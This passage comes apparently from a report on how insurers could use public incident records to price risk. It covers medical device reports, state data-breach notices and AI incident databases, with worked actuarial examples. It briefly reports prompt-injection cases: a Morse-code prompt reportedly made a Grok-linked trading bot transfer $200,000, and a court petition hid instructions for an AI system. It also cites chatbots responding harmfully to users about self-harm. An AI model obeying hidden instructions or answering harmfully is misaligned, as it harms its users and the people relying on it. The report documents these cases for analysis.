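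The warnings also come too late if companies hold back their reports. In 2021, Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because of crumbling foam. It had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA, according to an investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica cited by MedTech Dive. GAO's Marcia Crosse told The Cancer Letter that harm from power morcellators, surgical tools that cut up tissue inside the body, went unnoticed because nobody was filing reports. The FDA had reports on staplers for years, but surgeons could not see them. The agency began a safety review only after journalists wrote about the hidden data, and tightened its oversight of staplers in 2021, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*.

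### Counting patients instead of reports

Researchers who want to calculate a rate from MAUDE reports have to find the exposure elsewhere, and sometimes have to guess it. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* covers 1,016 reports on a magnetic spinal rod for children. The manufacturer does not say how many children have received one. An outside source put the number at 3,000 by May 2019, and the researchers assumed another 3,000 by late 2023, which gives about one report for every six children. If they had assumed another 1,500 instead, the rate would have been about one for every four children, and with another 6,000 it would have been about one for every nine.

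Active surveillance can measure failure rates without guesswork or manufacturer reports. Analysts regularly search health records and insurance claims, which cover patients whose devices work well as well as those whose devices fail. If the records show that 20,000 people received an implant and 400 of them had it removed within a year, the removal rate is 2%. The National Academies point out that clinical registries record a whole population of patients and follow them up, so registries can also provide these rates for the procedures they cover. The same records could reveal errors in AI tools that no single report can. For example, an analyst could compare a diagnostic tool's predictions with what doctors later found in thousands of patients, and would notice if most patients given an 80% risk score were healthy.

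A 2012 law requires the FDA to build such a system, but progress has been slow. In 2024 the agency planned to start with two types of device by December and expand over five years, according to MedTech Dive. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2024) describes the plan and identifies funding and the limited use of device identifiers as the main obstacles. Every device is supposed to have a unique code, but hospitals and insurers rarely record it, citing the administrative burden, according to ICIJ's *US government audit identifies challenges in FDA's monitoring of medical devices*. AI software would be even harder to track, because an analyst would also need to know which version examined which patient.

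MAUDE therefore fails the test on underreporting. The share of incidents that get reported is unknown and has shifted with laws, training and exemptions, and a tenth of the reports with usable dates arrive more than six months late. MAUDE does somewhat better on consistent categories because reporters use standard codes, but manufacturers choose the codes themselves and file about one death in six under the wrong event type. It also lacks the exposure data and loss amounts that actuarial models need. Its one clear advantage over the public aviation reports is that it names the manufacturer, the model and often the lot, so an insurer can look up an applicant's product before quoting and see whether several failures involve the same product.

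## Public notices of data breaches and the cyber insurance models built on them

US states require companies to tell people when someone gains unauthorised access to their personal data. Many also require a report to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, and some attorneys general publish them. Actuaries have studied these breach reports in more depth than the aviation or medical device reports. They have estimated how many breaches companies have yet to report, tested whether standard categories help to predict losses, and tried to measure how bad the worst losses could be.

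### What the state laws make public

California has had a breach notification law since 2002, and the last two states, Alabama and South Dakota, followed in 2018. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evolution of Data Breach Reporting Patterns and Frequency*, compare what these laws require. In 2021, the duty to notify the attorney general varied widely across the 50 states, the District of Columbia and three territories:

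| Breaches that companies must report to the attorney general | Number of jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| All | 14 |
| Those affecting more than 250 residents | 4 |
| Those affecting more than 500 residents | 8 |
| Those affecting more than 1,000 residents | 7 |
| Other rules | 4 |

Indiana requires companies to report every breach, and only 7% of the breaches it publishes affect more than 500 of its residents. Washington requires a report only when a breach affects more than 500 residents, and 90% of the breaches it publishes are above that size. Washington's share is higher because companies don't have to report small breaches there, so it is not evidence that they suffer larger ones.

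As of June 2023, 17 attorneys general published the breach reports they collected, but only eight clearly gave the date of the breach as well as the date of the report. Avanzi and colleagues compare the fields in 13 states' lists. Six include the cause of the breach or the kind of information exposed, and only Maryland's includes both. None includes the cost of the breach.

A company whose breach affects people in several states has to notify each state separately, so combining the states' lists would count some breaches many times. Companies also send updates, which officials sometimes enter as new breaches.

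The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit organisation, combined state notices with federal reports on health data in a national database that researchers have used widely. Its archive for 2005 to 2018 is hard to use for measuring trends because it does not record when breaches occurred and probably grew whenever another state began to collect reports. California began requiring notices to its attorney general in 2012 and Washington in 2015, and California alone supplied almost 10% of the entries. Such changes in the law can greatly increase the number of notices. In Australia, companies sent 712% more notices under a new mandatory scheme than in the previous year, when reporting was voluntary.

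### Why studies disagree about the trend

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether breaches are becoming more common. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) summarises the earlier work. Maillart and Sornette found strong growth until July 2006 and a stable period afterwards. For 2005 to 2015, Edwards and colleagues found no increase, while Romanosky found a rise in the number of cyber events. Wheatley and colleagues found an increase over a similar period, but only for hacking.

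Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the data. Edwards and colleagues counted data breaches in the Clearinghouse's archive, whereas Romanosky used Advisen, a commercial database with a broader definition of cyber events.

Delays also distort the trend. Eling and colleagues found that events in Advisen went unnoticed for an average of 182 days (median 33), then took another 836 days to enter the database (median 538). The second delay is so long mainly because Advisen began collecting data in 2007 but created most of its entries much later, especially between 2016 and 2018. Because many recent events are still missing, a chart of Advisen's events ends in a false decline, whichever year an analyst downloads the data. After correcting for both delays, Eling and colleagues found that malicious events had grown exponentially for two decades, apart from a dip in 2018 and 2019.

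This correction adds events not yet in the database, but it cannot remove growth from better coverage. Eling and colleagues also found growth in malicious events in SAS OpRisk, a database of losses above $100,000, so small incidents alone don't explain the trend. But both databases take some of their data from the news, and media interest in cyberattacks has grown.

Sources also differ in how they count breaches at suppliers. In 2017, a breach at the travel company Sabre affected many businesses that used its booking system. The Clearinghouse recorded one breach, but the state lists show many, because each affected business had to report separately. Suppose ten suppliers have a breach each year, and each breach affects five client companies in the first year and 15 in the second. A count of suppliers stays at ten, while a count of all affected companies, including the suppliers, rises from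 60 to 160. An insurer needs to count every affected company, because each one may have its own policy and make its own claim. Counts of AI incidents have the same problem when many businesses use one model.

### Correcting for late reports

Actuaries correct for late reports with a run-off triangle. In the invented example below, each row covers the breaches that occurred in one quarter, and the columns show how many of them companies had reported after one, two, three and four quarters. Companies report every breach within four quarters, and the analyst is looking at the data at the end of the fourth quarter:

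| Quarter of the breach | After 1 quarter | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Second | 30 | 60 | 80 | |
| Third | 36 | 72 | | |
| Fourth | 42 | | | |

The latest totals for the four quarters are 100, 80, 72 and 42, which looks like a steep fall. The standard correction, the chain-ladder method, uses the older rows to estimate how much the newer ones will grow. Between the first and second columns, the total for the first three rows doubled from 96 to 192. Between the second and third columns, the total for the first two rows grew from 120 to 160, a factor of 1.33. Between the third and fourth columns, the first row grew from 80 to 100, a factor of 1.25. The estimates are therefore:

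- second quarter: 80 × 1.25 = 100
- third quarter: 72 × 1.33 × 1.25 = 120
- fourth quarter: 42 × 2 × 1.33 × 1.25 = 140

So the number of breaches rose by 40% over the year.

The chain-ladder method assumes that companies keep reporting at the same pace, but reporting slowed in the eight states that publish breach dates. Companies reported more than 30% of 2017 breaches in the quarter they occurred, but less than 15% of 2021 breaches. If the share in the example fell from 30% to 15% in the fourth quarter, the 140 breaches would produce only 21 early reports. The chain-ladder estimate would then be 21 × 3.33, or 70, which would show a 30% fall in a year when breaches rose by 40%.

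Avanzi and colleagues therefore let the pace of reporting change. Their model predicts how many breaches from quarter *i* companies will report after a delay of *j* quarters. In simplified form:

log(expected reports) = trend in breaches (*i*) + reporting curve (*j*) + change in the curve over time (*i* and *j*) + effects of particular calendar quarters

If the model had only the first two terms, with a separate parameter for every row and column, it would give the same answer as the chain-ladder method. The third term accounts for slowdowns in reporting, and the fourth accounts for quarters in which an attorney general received unusually few or many notices. For example, Indiana received 24% fewer notices of small breaches than expected in the last quarter of 2017 and 31% more in the next quarter.

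Even this model leaves some uncertainty. In the example, 21 early reports could come from 70 breaches at the old pace of reporting or from 140 at the new one, and an analyst cannot tell which from the fourth row alone. The analyst has to assume that delays are still changing as they did in earlier quarters. The estimates for the newest quarters, which matter most for a forecast, depend most on this assumption.

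### What remains of the trend

Avanzi and colleagues divided the breaches into 15 groups by state and by the number of residents affected. For each state, they used only the period when companies had to notify the attorney general and the published list was reasonably complete. This makes it more plausible that the share of breaches reported was constant, but they did not measure that share.

Reporting slowed in most states. For California breaches that affected more than 500 residents, companies took two quarters to report 65% of the breaches from early 2012, but three quarters to report the same share of those from late 2021. The average delay for small breaches in Indiana rose from 2.2 quarters in 2017 to 2.9 in 2021. Avanzi and colleagues could not tell whether companies were taking longer to discover breaches or longer to report them, because most states do not publish discovery dates.

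The number of breaches seems to fall after 2020 until it is corrected for delay, which makes it fairly stable to the end of 2019 and higher from the first quarter of 2020. Avanzi and colleagues call this an upward trend, but their detailed results look more like a single step. They describe a break in early 2020 for 12 of the groups. The number of breaches jumped and then levelled off in eight of these, and jumped and partly fell back in two. It kept rising only for large breaches in California and small ones in Indiana. The data are also short, ending in mid-2020 for Maine and no later than the end of 2021 elsewhere.

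A few breaches at large suppliers could have caused the step without any increase in attacks, because the state lists count every company affected. Breaches also rose and fell at similar times in different states. This could be because many breaches affect residents of several states, because companies share suppliers, or because attackers were more active everywhere in some quarters. Avanzi and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Shared suppliers and waves of attacks would both expose an insurer to accumulation risk.

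Another gap is that Avanzi and colleagues only assume that exposure, the number of companies covered by each law, stayed roughly constant. If more companies began to hold data on over 500 Californians, some of the increase would come from growth in exposure.

### A test for selection bias

Without a reporting law, databases might also contain mostly large breaches at well-known companies, and smaller ones should appear once reporting becomes compulsory. To test Advisen for this selection bias, Eling and colleagues compared incidents from the six months before and the six months after notification laws took effect in 17 states, each with at least ten incidents in both periods. They compared financial losses, accounts affected, and the victims' revenue and number of employees. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and they concluded that selection bias was probably not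 a serious concern.

This is mildly reassuring about the mix of incidents in Advisen, but the test could easily have missed a real change. With ten incidents in each group, a standard t-test detects a difference of half a standard deviation less than one time in five. The comparison of financial losses is even weaker, because Advisen has no loss amount for most incidents.

The test also does not cover the number of reports, which a law can raise even if the mix of large and small breaches stays the same. The evidence on report counts is much less reassuring, since Australian breach notices and US medical device reports both jumped after new laws.

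### Do standard categories predict losses?

Cyber insurers and regulators sort incidents into types, such as malicious breaches, lost devices and extortion. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber Risk Taxonomies*, tested whether such sorting helps forecast the size of losses. They used 165,545 events from Advisen for 2008 to 2021, of which only about 4,300 had a recorded loss. They sorted the losses with seven taxonomies, including Advisen's own list of 14 types, a simpler list of four, one that treats cyber incidents as a form of operational risk, and two that draw on US and Australian government guidance.

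For each taxonomy, they fitted a model to five years of losses and used it to forecast the distribution of losses in the following year. They repeated this, moving the five-year window forward one year at a time, to produce forecasts for 2013 to 2021. All the models also included the victim's size, sector and location. For comparison, they made forecasts with no categories and with four randomly assigned categories.

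Most taxonomies did no better than random labels or no labels. Only the taxonomy from Australian guidance, which combines the type of event with the importance of the victim's sector, beat the model without categories on all four versions of the main score. That result was significant at the 5% level but not at 1%. The four-type taxonomy also did better when the score emphasised the largest losses. With seven taxonomies and four versions of the score, a few modest successes are weak evidence that taxonomies help.

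The test might have missed a real benefit. Malavasi and colleagues estimate that they would need another 40 to 50 years of data to have a good chance of detecting one with the version of the score that weights all losses equally. But the version that emphasises the largest losses needed only 50 to 100 observations in their simulations, so a small sample is a less convincing explanation for finding no benefit with that version.

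Malavasi and colleagues conclude that categories help to forecast frequency, but their results only partly support this. The difference from a model without categories is statistically significant in four of the nine years, and in none after 2017. They also used a chi-squared test, which can show that two sets of forecasts differ without showing which is more accurate.

The choice of taxonomy can change a premium. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why cyber risk classifications may be mispricing insurance cover* describes a case study of a US financial company with $1 billion in annual revenue. When the researchers used categories to model both frequency and severity, the premiums varied widely between taxonomies but were not statistically distinguishable. When they used categories only for frequency, the premiums were much closer together. The researchers recommend that insurers estimate severity without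 categories.

The taxonomies probably forecast losses badly because most had a different purpose. Malavasi told UNSW BusinessThink that they help people plan what to do after a breach, "but not so much in predictive or forecasting the risk". A stolen laptop and a hacked server require different responses, but either could expose ten records or ten million. Categories of AI incidents may have the same weakness if regulators design them only to decide who should investigate.

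### How large the worst losses could be

Researchers have not settled whether the typical cyber loss is growing. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning found in the 2022 version of *Time dynamics of cyber risk* that losses were becoming smaller, but in the 2023 version they found no significant change.

The largest losses matter more to an insurer, because a few of them can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Actuaries describe how common they are with a tail index, ζ. Above some high amount,

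probability that a loss exceeds *x* ≈ *C* / *x*^ζ

where *C* is a constant. A lower index means more extreme losses. With an index of 1, losses above $100 million are a tenth as common as losses above $10 million. If the index is 1 or lower, the theoretical mean is infinite. In practice, the average loss in the data never settles down, because sooner or later a new record loss outweighs much of what came before.

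Eling and colleagues estimated the index for financial losses in two databases:

| Type of event and database | Losses used | Tail index | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, Advisen | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 |
| Negligent, Advisen | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| Malicious, SAS OpRisk | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.29 |
| Negligent, SAS OpRisk | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66 to 1.64 |

They conclude that the mean is infinite in most cases, but three of the four intervals include values on both sides of 1.

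No company can lose an infinite amount, and an insurer can cap its own losses with a policy limit. But the higher the limit, the more the index matters. Suppose that losses above $1 million follow the formula exactly, and take the two ends of the interval for malicious events in Advisen. The average payout on a loss of at least $1 million would then be:

| Policy limit | Index of 1.17 | Index of 0.63 |
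|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2.9 million | $4.6 million |
| $100 million | $4.2 million | $13.1 million |
| $1 billion | $5.1 million | $33.1 million |

The higher figure is about 60% above the lower one with a limit of $10 million, and more than six times the lower one with a limit of $1 billion. Both figures are consistent with the data. This uncertainty helps explain why insurers keep limits low. Most cyber policies offer less than $1 million of cover, according to Eling and colleagues.

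The estimates also depend on the method and on the quality of the largest figures. Peters, Malavasi and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber loss model risk translates to premium mispricing and risk sensitivity*, found a loss amount for only 3.53% of the events in Advisen. For the finance sector, they used six methods and got indices between about 0.11 and 0.28. These are much lower than Eling and colleagues' estimates, probably because Peters and colleagues fitted losses as small as $10, not just the largest ones.

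Advisen acknowledged to Peters and colleagues that it is hard to measure every part of a loss accurately. Recorded losses of a billion dollars or more are often rounded, and a company may never pay the full amount of a large award. Peters and colleagues therefore also used methods that leave out some of the largest losses or give them less weight. This reduces the effect of inaccurate records, but if the records are right, it could make extreme losses look rarer than they are. Depending on the method, the premium ranged from affordable to so high that the risk was effectively uninsurable. An AI insurer that uses severity estimates from cyber insurance would take on the same uncertainty.

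### What cyber insurers came to rely on

Insurers began selling cyber policies in the late 1990s, before states had breach notification laws. Researchers published the first statistical studies of actual cyber losses only around 2010. The joint analysis of eight states appeared in 2025, 23 years after California's law. Its co-author Bernard Wong noticed the state lists while looking into the Clearinghouse's database and found them "surprisingly untapped by researchers", according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*.

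Insurers expanded their cyber business without waiting for this research. US insurers wrote about $6.5 billion in cyber premiums in 2021, 61% more than the year before. As they sold more policies, they built up their own claims records. These records suit pricing much better than public notices, because an insurer knows how many policies it sold and what each claim cost.

Claims figures can still mislead. Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Cyber Risk and Insurance Landscape* reports that Allianz Commercial received around 300 cyber claims in the first half of 2025, about as many as a year earlier, while their severity fell by more than 50%. The article attributes the drop to larger companies' investments in security. That may be right, but average severity can also halve because the previous year happened to include one or two huge claims. Under the usual actuarial standard, which requires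 1,082 claims for full weight, 300 claims get only about half weight, even for estimating frequency.

Delays affect insurers' own records too. Some policies cover any breach the customer discovers during the policy period, even if it happened earlier. The longer breaches take to discover, the more applicants will have one they don't know about when they buy the policy. Avanzi and colleagues therefore advise insurers to look at an applicant's past security as well as its current defences. A company that introduced stronger login checks a month ago is a worse risk than one that did so a year ago.

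Many insurers also scan an applicant's internet-facing systems for known weaknesses before offering a policy. A scan shows the applicant's current condition, which helps when past losses are a poor guide, but it misses anything not visible from outside. In 2021, more than 20 years after the first cyber policies, several large insurers founded CyberAcuView to pool their data.

Underreporting is less of a problem in breach notices than in the aviation or device reports. Nobody has measured what share of breaches companies report, but analysts can reasonably assume that it is fairly stable within a state whose rules stay the same. They can also measure reporting delays and partly correct for them. The notices' categories are only partly consistent. A threshold of 500 residents is easy to apply consistently, but thresholds vary between states, few states publish the cause of a breach, and standard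 cyber taxonomies add little to forecasts of losses. For actuarial models, the notices are useful mainly as a check on breach frequency. They name the company, so an analyst can look up its size and sector, but they omit what the breach cost.

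## AI incident databases compiled from press reports

No law requires companies to report most of the harm their AI systems cause, so the broadest public records come from the news. People select the stories for the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to select them. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts the AIID's cases into categories. The totals depend on what reporters cover and what volunteers and software select, as well as on how much harm occurs. Journalists nonetheless cite the rising totals as a sign of growing harm.

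### How cases enter the databases

Anyone can send the AIID a news story. Editors then decide whether it describes an incident and whether the database already has it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by about May 2026, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 submissions and anonymous contributors had sent another 934. Most contributors submit stories they happen to read rather than search for them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents. If one or two of them lost interest, the number of new incidents recorded could fall noticeably.

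The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* takes clusters of articles about the same event from a news service. Language models label each cluster as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or something else. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit that makes the news two weeks after the event may enter the database as a second incident.

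The AIAAIC Repository covers "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", including job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. It held 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

The AIID and AIM are both growing quickly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), a quarterly post on the AIID's blog, lists 101 new entries for August to October 2025. The next two quarters added about 108 each, and a later roundup lists 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). By mid-November, the newest entry on the AIID's front page was number 1828, so the pace had risen from about one entry a day to about two. The OECD's AIM listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and 19,600 in early December.

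A stricter count removes much of the OECD's total. *Whose Risks Count?* merged all three collections, dropped AIM events in which AI had caused no actual harm, and combined reports of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 (68%) came from AIM and matched nothing in the AIID or AIAAIC. The true overlap is probably somewhat larger, because the language model that grouped the records was instructed to keep them separate when a match was uncertain.

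### What counts as one incident

The AIID counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred. AIAAIC's definition covers sudden public events that cause or could cause harm. Three events from the AIID show the difference:

| Event | AIID | OECD definition | AIAAIC definition | One per person harmed |
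|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm: a robotaxi in Zhuzhou, China, hits two pedestrians | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Near harm: a Zoox robotaxi crosses into the opposing lane and stops near oncoming traffic | 1 | 0 (1 hazard) | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated harm: Discord's automated moderation wrongly bans more than 8,000 users | 1 | 1, if a ban counts as harm | 1 | More than 8,000 |

The same events can count as three incidents, as one or two, or as more than 8,000, depending on the counting rules. The MIT tracker uses the count from the AI Incident Database (AIID). The EU's legal definition of a serious incident excludes near misses, as does the OECD's.

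The AIID also does not always treat repeated harm from one system as a single incident. It has one entry for all the Discord bans but four for four people who reportedly consulted ChatGPT about attacks or killings in Florida, Finland and Israel. Both choices are sensible for readers looking up a case, but an insurer cannot tell from the entries how many claims to expect.

The OECD's software also picks up events that few people would call incidents. Of nine entries dated 2 December 2026, six were hazards, and five of these were warnings from officials or public figures, including Elon Musk's view that AI could lead to human extinction. Another entry from that date, labelled an incident, concerns Anthropic's use of pirated books to train its models, which had happened long before. A rise in the combined total of incidents and hazards could therefore reflect more speeches about AI or more coverage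 of old disputes.

### Sorting incidents by cause, harm and risk

The main taxonomies answer different questions about an incident. In May 2026, for example, someone on X reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. An analyst might label the case as follows:

| Taxonomy | What it records | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | The system's goal, its technology and the technical cause, with a note of how certain each label is | Trading; language model; followed disguised instructions |
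| MIT causal taxonomy | Whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it arose | Human; intentional; after deployment |
| CSET AI Harm Framework, from a Georgetown University research centre | Whether the harm is tangible, whether it has occurred, and its type | Tangible; occurred; financial loss |
| MIT domain taxonomy | One of 24 risk types in seven domains | An attack on an AI system, or fraud |

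Both labels in the last row seem reasonable, but an insurer could match one to a cyberattack policy and the other to a crime policy.

Sidhu and colleagues found in July 2026 that nobody had applied any of these taxonomies to the whole AIID. The database hosts several because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. Because only part of the database is labelled, a rise in a category may only mean that someone labelled more entries. Taxonomies can also become outdated. A taxonomy of AI methods designed before transformers, the technology behind today's chatbots, would put most current incidents under "other".

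*Whose Risks Count?* has since filled part of this gap. Its researchers had a language model assign one of MIT's 24 risk types to each of the 9,001 merged incidents, using written rules for close calls. To check such labels, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On 100 incidents, the model and a human coder reached a kappa of 0.92 across all labels, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A second, smaller model from the same developer labelled a 10% sample. The two models agreed well on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90) but less consistently on which organisation had used the system (0.66 to 0.84). This matters to an insurer because that organisation may be its customer.

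Mengesha and colleagues had several raters decide whether AIID entries matched a precise question, such as one about injuries or property damage from autonomous vehicles. Agreement between two people, measured by kappa, averaged 0.56 for the vehicle question and 0.68 for one about chatbots. Agreement between a person and a language model averaged 0.69 and 0.81. These results suggest that human labels are an unreliable standard, but with only three or four raters per question, they do not show that the model was better.

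Two people can disagree about many incidents and still have a kappa of 0.56. Suppose each marks 20 of 100 incidents as matches. They would agree on 68 of the 100 by chance alone. At a kappa of 0.56 they agree on about 86, but their lists share only 13 incidents, so about a third of each list differs even though the totals are the same.

Inconsistent labels now look like the easiest weakness to fix in these databases. Anyone can have a model apply a published set of rules to every entry, and repeat the process when the rules change. However, two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes, so people still need to check the labels. The databases would also still lack incidents that the press never reported.

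### Which harms reach the news

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between an incident and a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, and record it. The record must reach someone who reports it, the report must reach the database, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

Small changes at each step compound. If half of all incidents passed each of the six steps, only 1.6% would reach the database. If 60% passed each step, 4.7% would, and the count would triple without any change in harm. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but growing public interest in AI could plausibly raise several of them at once.

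Novel incidents are more likely to enter these databases. A chatbot that shocks an American user can go viral within hours. If a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes, the lender may replace it before anyone spots the pattern. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the press favours surprising or controversial cases, that volunteers submit only a very small fraction of the AI incidents in the media, and that almost all the reports they submit are in English. This selection makes the data less useful for pricing, because insurers most need data on frequent, ordinary losses, and journalists lose interest in a type of failure as it becomes ordinary.

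Famous companies also dominate the records. Of the 1,901 incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* matched to the securities filings of companies registered in the US, 76% involved Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon or Microsoft. Some of this must reflect exposure, since these companies have so many users, but without usage figures nobody can tell how much is due to fame instead.

The editors' interests also affect the count. Of the 148 entries that the AIID added between May and July 2026, 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what he was researching and do not measure how often harm occurs. His search also suggests that local news in other countries may contain many incidents the database has not recorded.

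Mengesha and colleagues also give an idea of how much harm never reaches the databases. They asked how many conversations in the US each year involve a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They searched both databases and made a separate estimate from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
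|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Individual cases in AIM, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Estimated share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.55 |

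The raw AIM count rose almost tenfold while the estimated rate of harmful responses fell by nearly half. Adding up the people the entries describe as affected would have been even more misleading. The AIID total would have risen from two to at least 10,014 in 2025, mainly because two entries described general patterns across whole platforms.

The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and the figures on harmful responses come from conversations that OpenAI considered challenging, so 60% is probably too high. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimated only a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell. The databases also mostly record deaths, injuries and lawsuits, which may follow a different trend from harmful responses. Still, these errors are far too small to explain the gap between a handful of entries and millions of conversations.

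### From counts to forecasts

The simplest forecast extends the trend in the number of recorded incidents, but that number depends on press coverage and volunteer work as much as on harm. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Five more years of 50% growth would multiply the count by 7.6.

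Delays distort the trend in the other direction. Of the first 122 entries that the AIID added between May and July 2026, only about a third concern events from those three months, and one is dated 2020. Counts for past years therefore keep growing, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that its figures may differ from the database's latest ones for this reason. The AIID's page on reporting lag shows the time from an event to its first news report, not to its entry in the database. An actuary could estimate the delay before entry from successive copies of the database and apply the correction used for data breaches, but a sudden change in what editors add, such as a new interest in Kosovo, would make that correction inaccurate.

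A forecasting question could also resolve on a database count, such as how many 2027 incidents the AIID will list. The question would have a definite answer if it specified the date of the count. But a forecaster who knew the editors' plans might beat one who knew a great deal about AI, so a high score on such questions would be weak evidence that someone can predict harm.

Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis in AI safety as nascent and note that other fields, including epidemiology and aviation, routinely forecast incidents. Better forecasts need at least some measure of exposure. The most ambitious attempt to include one is Trout and colleagues' ratio of incidents to usage, which fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025.

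They divided each data series by its own 2023 value, where it had one, and averaged the results into two indices. The incident index combines four series:

- AIID entries on generative or frontier AI;
- lawsuits about such systems, 173 of them over the three years;
- OpenAI's counts of user notices, moderation actions and reports of child abuse material;
- Anthropic's counts of banned accounts and reports of child abuse material.

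The usage index combines Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed and business spending on AI models. Trout and colleagues counted business spending twice because the other series mostly concern consumers. By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26, so

incident-to-usage ratio = 3.77 / 19.26 ≈ 0.20

Leaving out any one series puts the ratio between 0.11 and 0.31.

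The ratio fell in every variant except the one that leaves out both the AIID and the lawsuits. In that variant, the incident index reaches 146 times its starting value and the ratio rises sharply. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to missing company data for 2023, which seems right. But the result also means that the measured decline depends on press reports and court filings. AIID entries roughly doubled and lawsuits roughly tripled, while business spending grew 25-fold. The sensitivity checks show that no single series drives the decline, but they cannot rule out a bias that affects every series.

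Trout and colleagues acknowledge such biases. They think that growing underreporting in the AIID outweighs the incidents added by greater public attention, and they note that companies that invest in detection find more violations. Usage figures can also be biased, because models that reason at length use far more tokens, sometimes for little extra benefit. They also argue that the estimated decline is conservative because the companies' figures include harm the companies prevented. This is less convincing, because a constant share of prevented harm would cancel out of an index. The estimate would be conservative only if that share had grown.

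Like the ratio, the self-harm estimates suggest that harm grew more slowly than use. That makes it a little more likely that some kinds of AI use became safer. However, an insurer cannot derive a rate for a particular product from this evidence, and for deliberate misuse even the direction of the trend is unclear. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in deepfake scams or in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, partly because failed attacks go unreported. Scams and impersonation were the largest group in the AIID's batch for May to July 2026, with 27 of the 148 entries.

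### What the databases can still do

These records contain little that an actuary could use in a pricing model. According to the comparison in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, both the AIID and AIAAIC record who developed and deployed a system, and AIAAIC also records the country, sector and technology. Neither has a field for how much a system is used or a separate field for financial loss. Some AIID titles mention a loss, usually from fraud, with amounts in one quarterly batch ranging from about $2,000 to nearly $1 million, but nobody knows how typical these victims are.

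The entries also rarely let an insurer trace several losses to one fault. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public databases usually lack an agent's activity logs and written reasoning, which investigators need to find the cause. Two entries may name the same model even though one failure came from the model and the other from a customer's faulty software.

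The databases are much better at revealing new types of harm. In recent AIID entries, scammers sent the owners of missing dogs AI-generated pictures of their pets and asked for money for vet bills, and a petition to a Brazilian labour court contained hidden instructions for the court's AI system. One such case can be enough for an underwriter to add a question to an application form or reword an exclusion.

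Press records can also expose gaps in official ones. Of the 1,901 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*, companies reported only 33 in their securities filings, although they have to disclose only what matters to investors. Once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply, a regulator could take 100 press incidents that clearly meet the legal definition and look for each in its own files. If it found 60, companies would be reporting about 60% of publicised incidents. They would probably report a smaller share of other incidents, because a company has more reason to report an event that the regulator has already read about. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many incidents are on neither. Since the EU's reports will not be public, only the authorities could make these comparisons unless they gave researchers access.

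## Crash reports and insurance claims for automated vehicles

Driverless taxis come closer than any other AI system to having the data an insurer needs to set a price. Operators know how many miles the taxis drive, crashes are hard to miss, repairs and injuries have familiar costs, and human drivers provide a benchmark. However, the US crash-reporting rule requires companies to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

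### The Standing General Order

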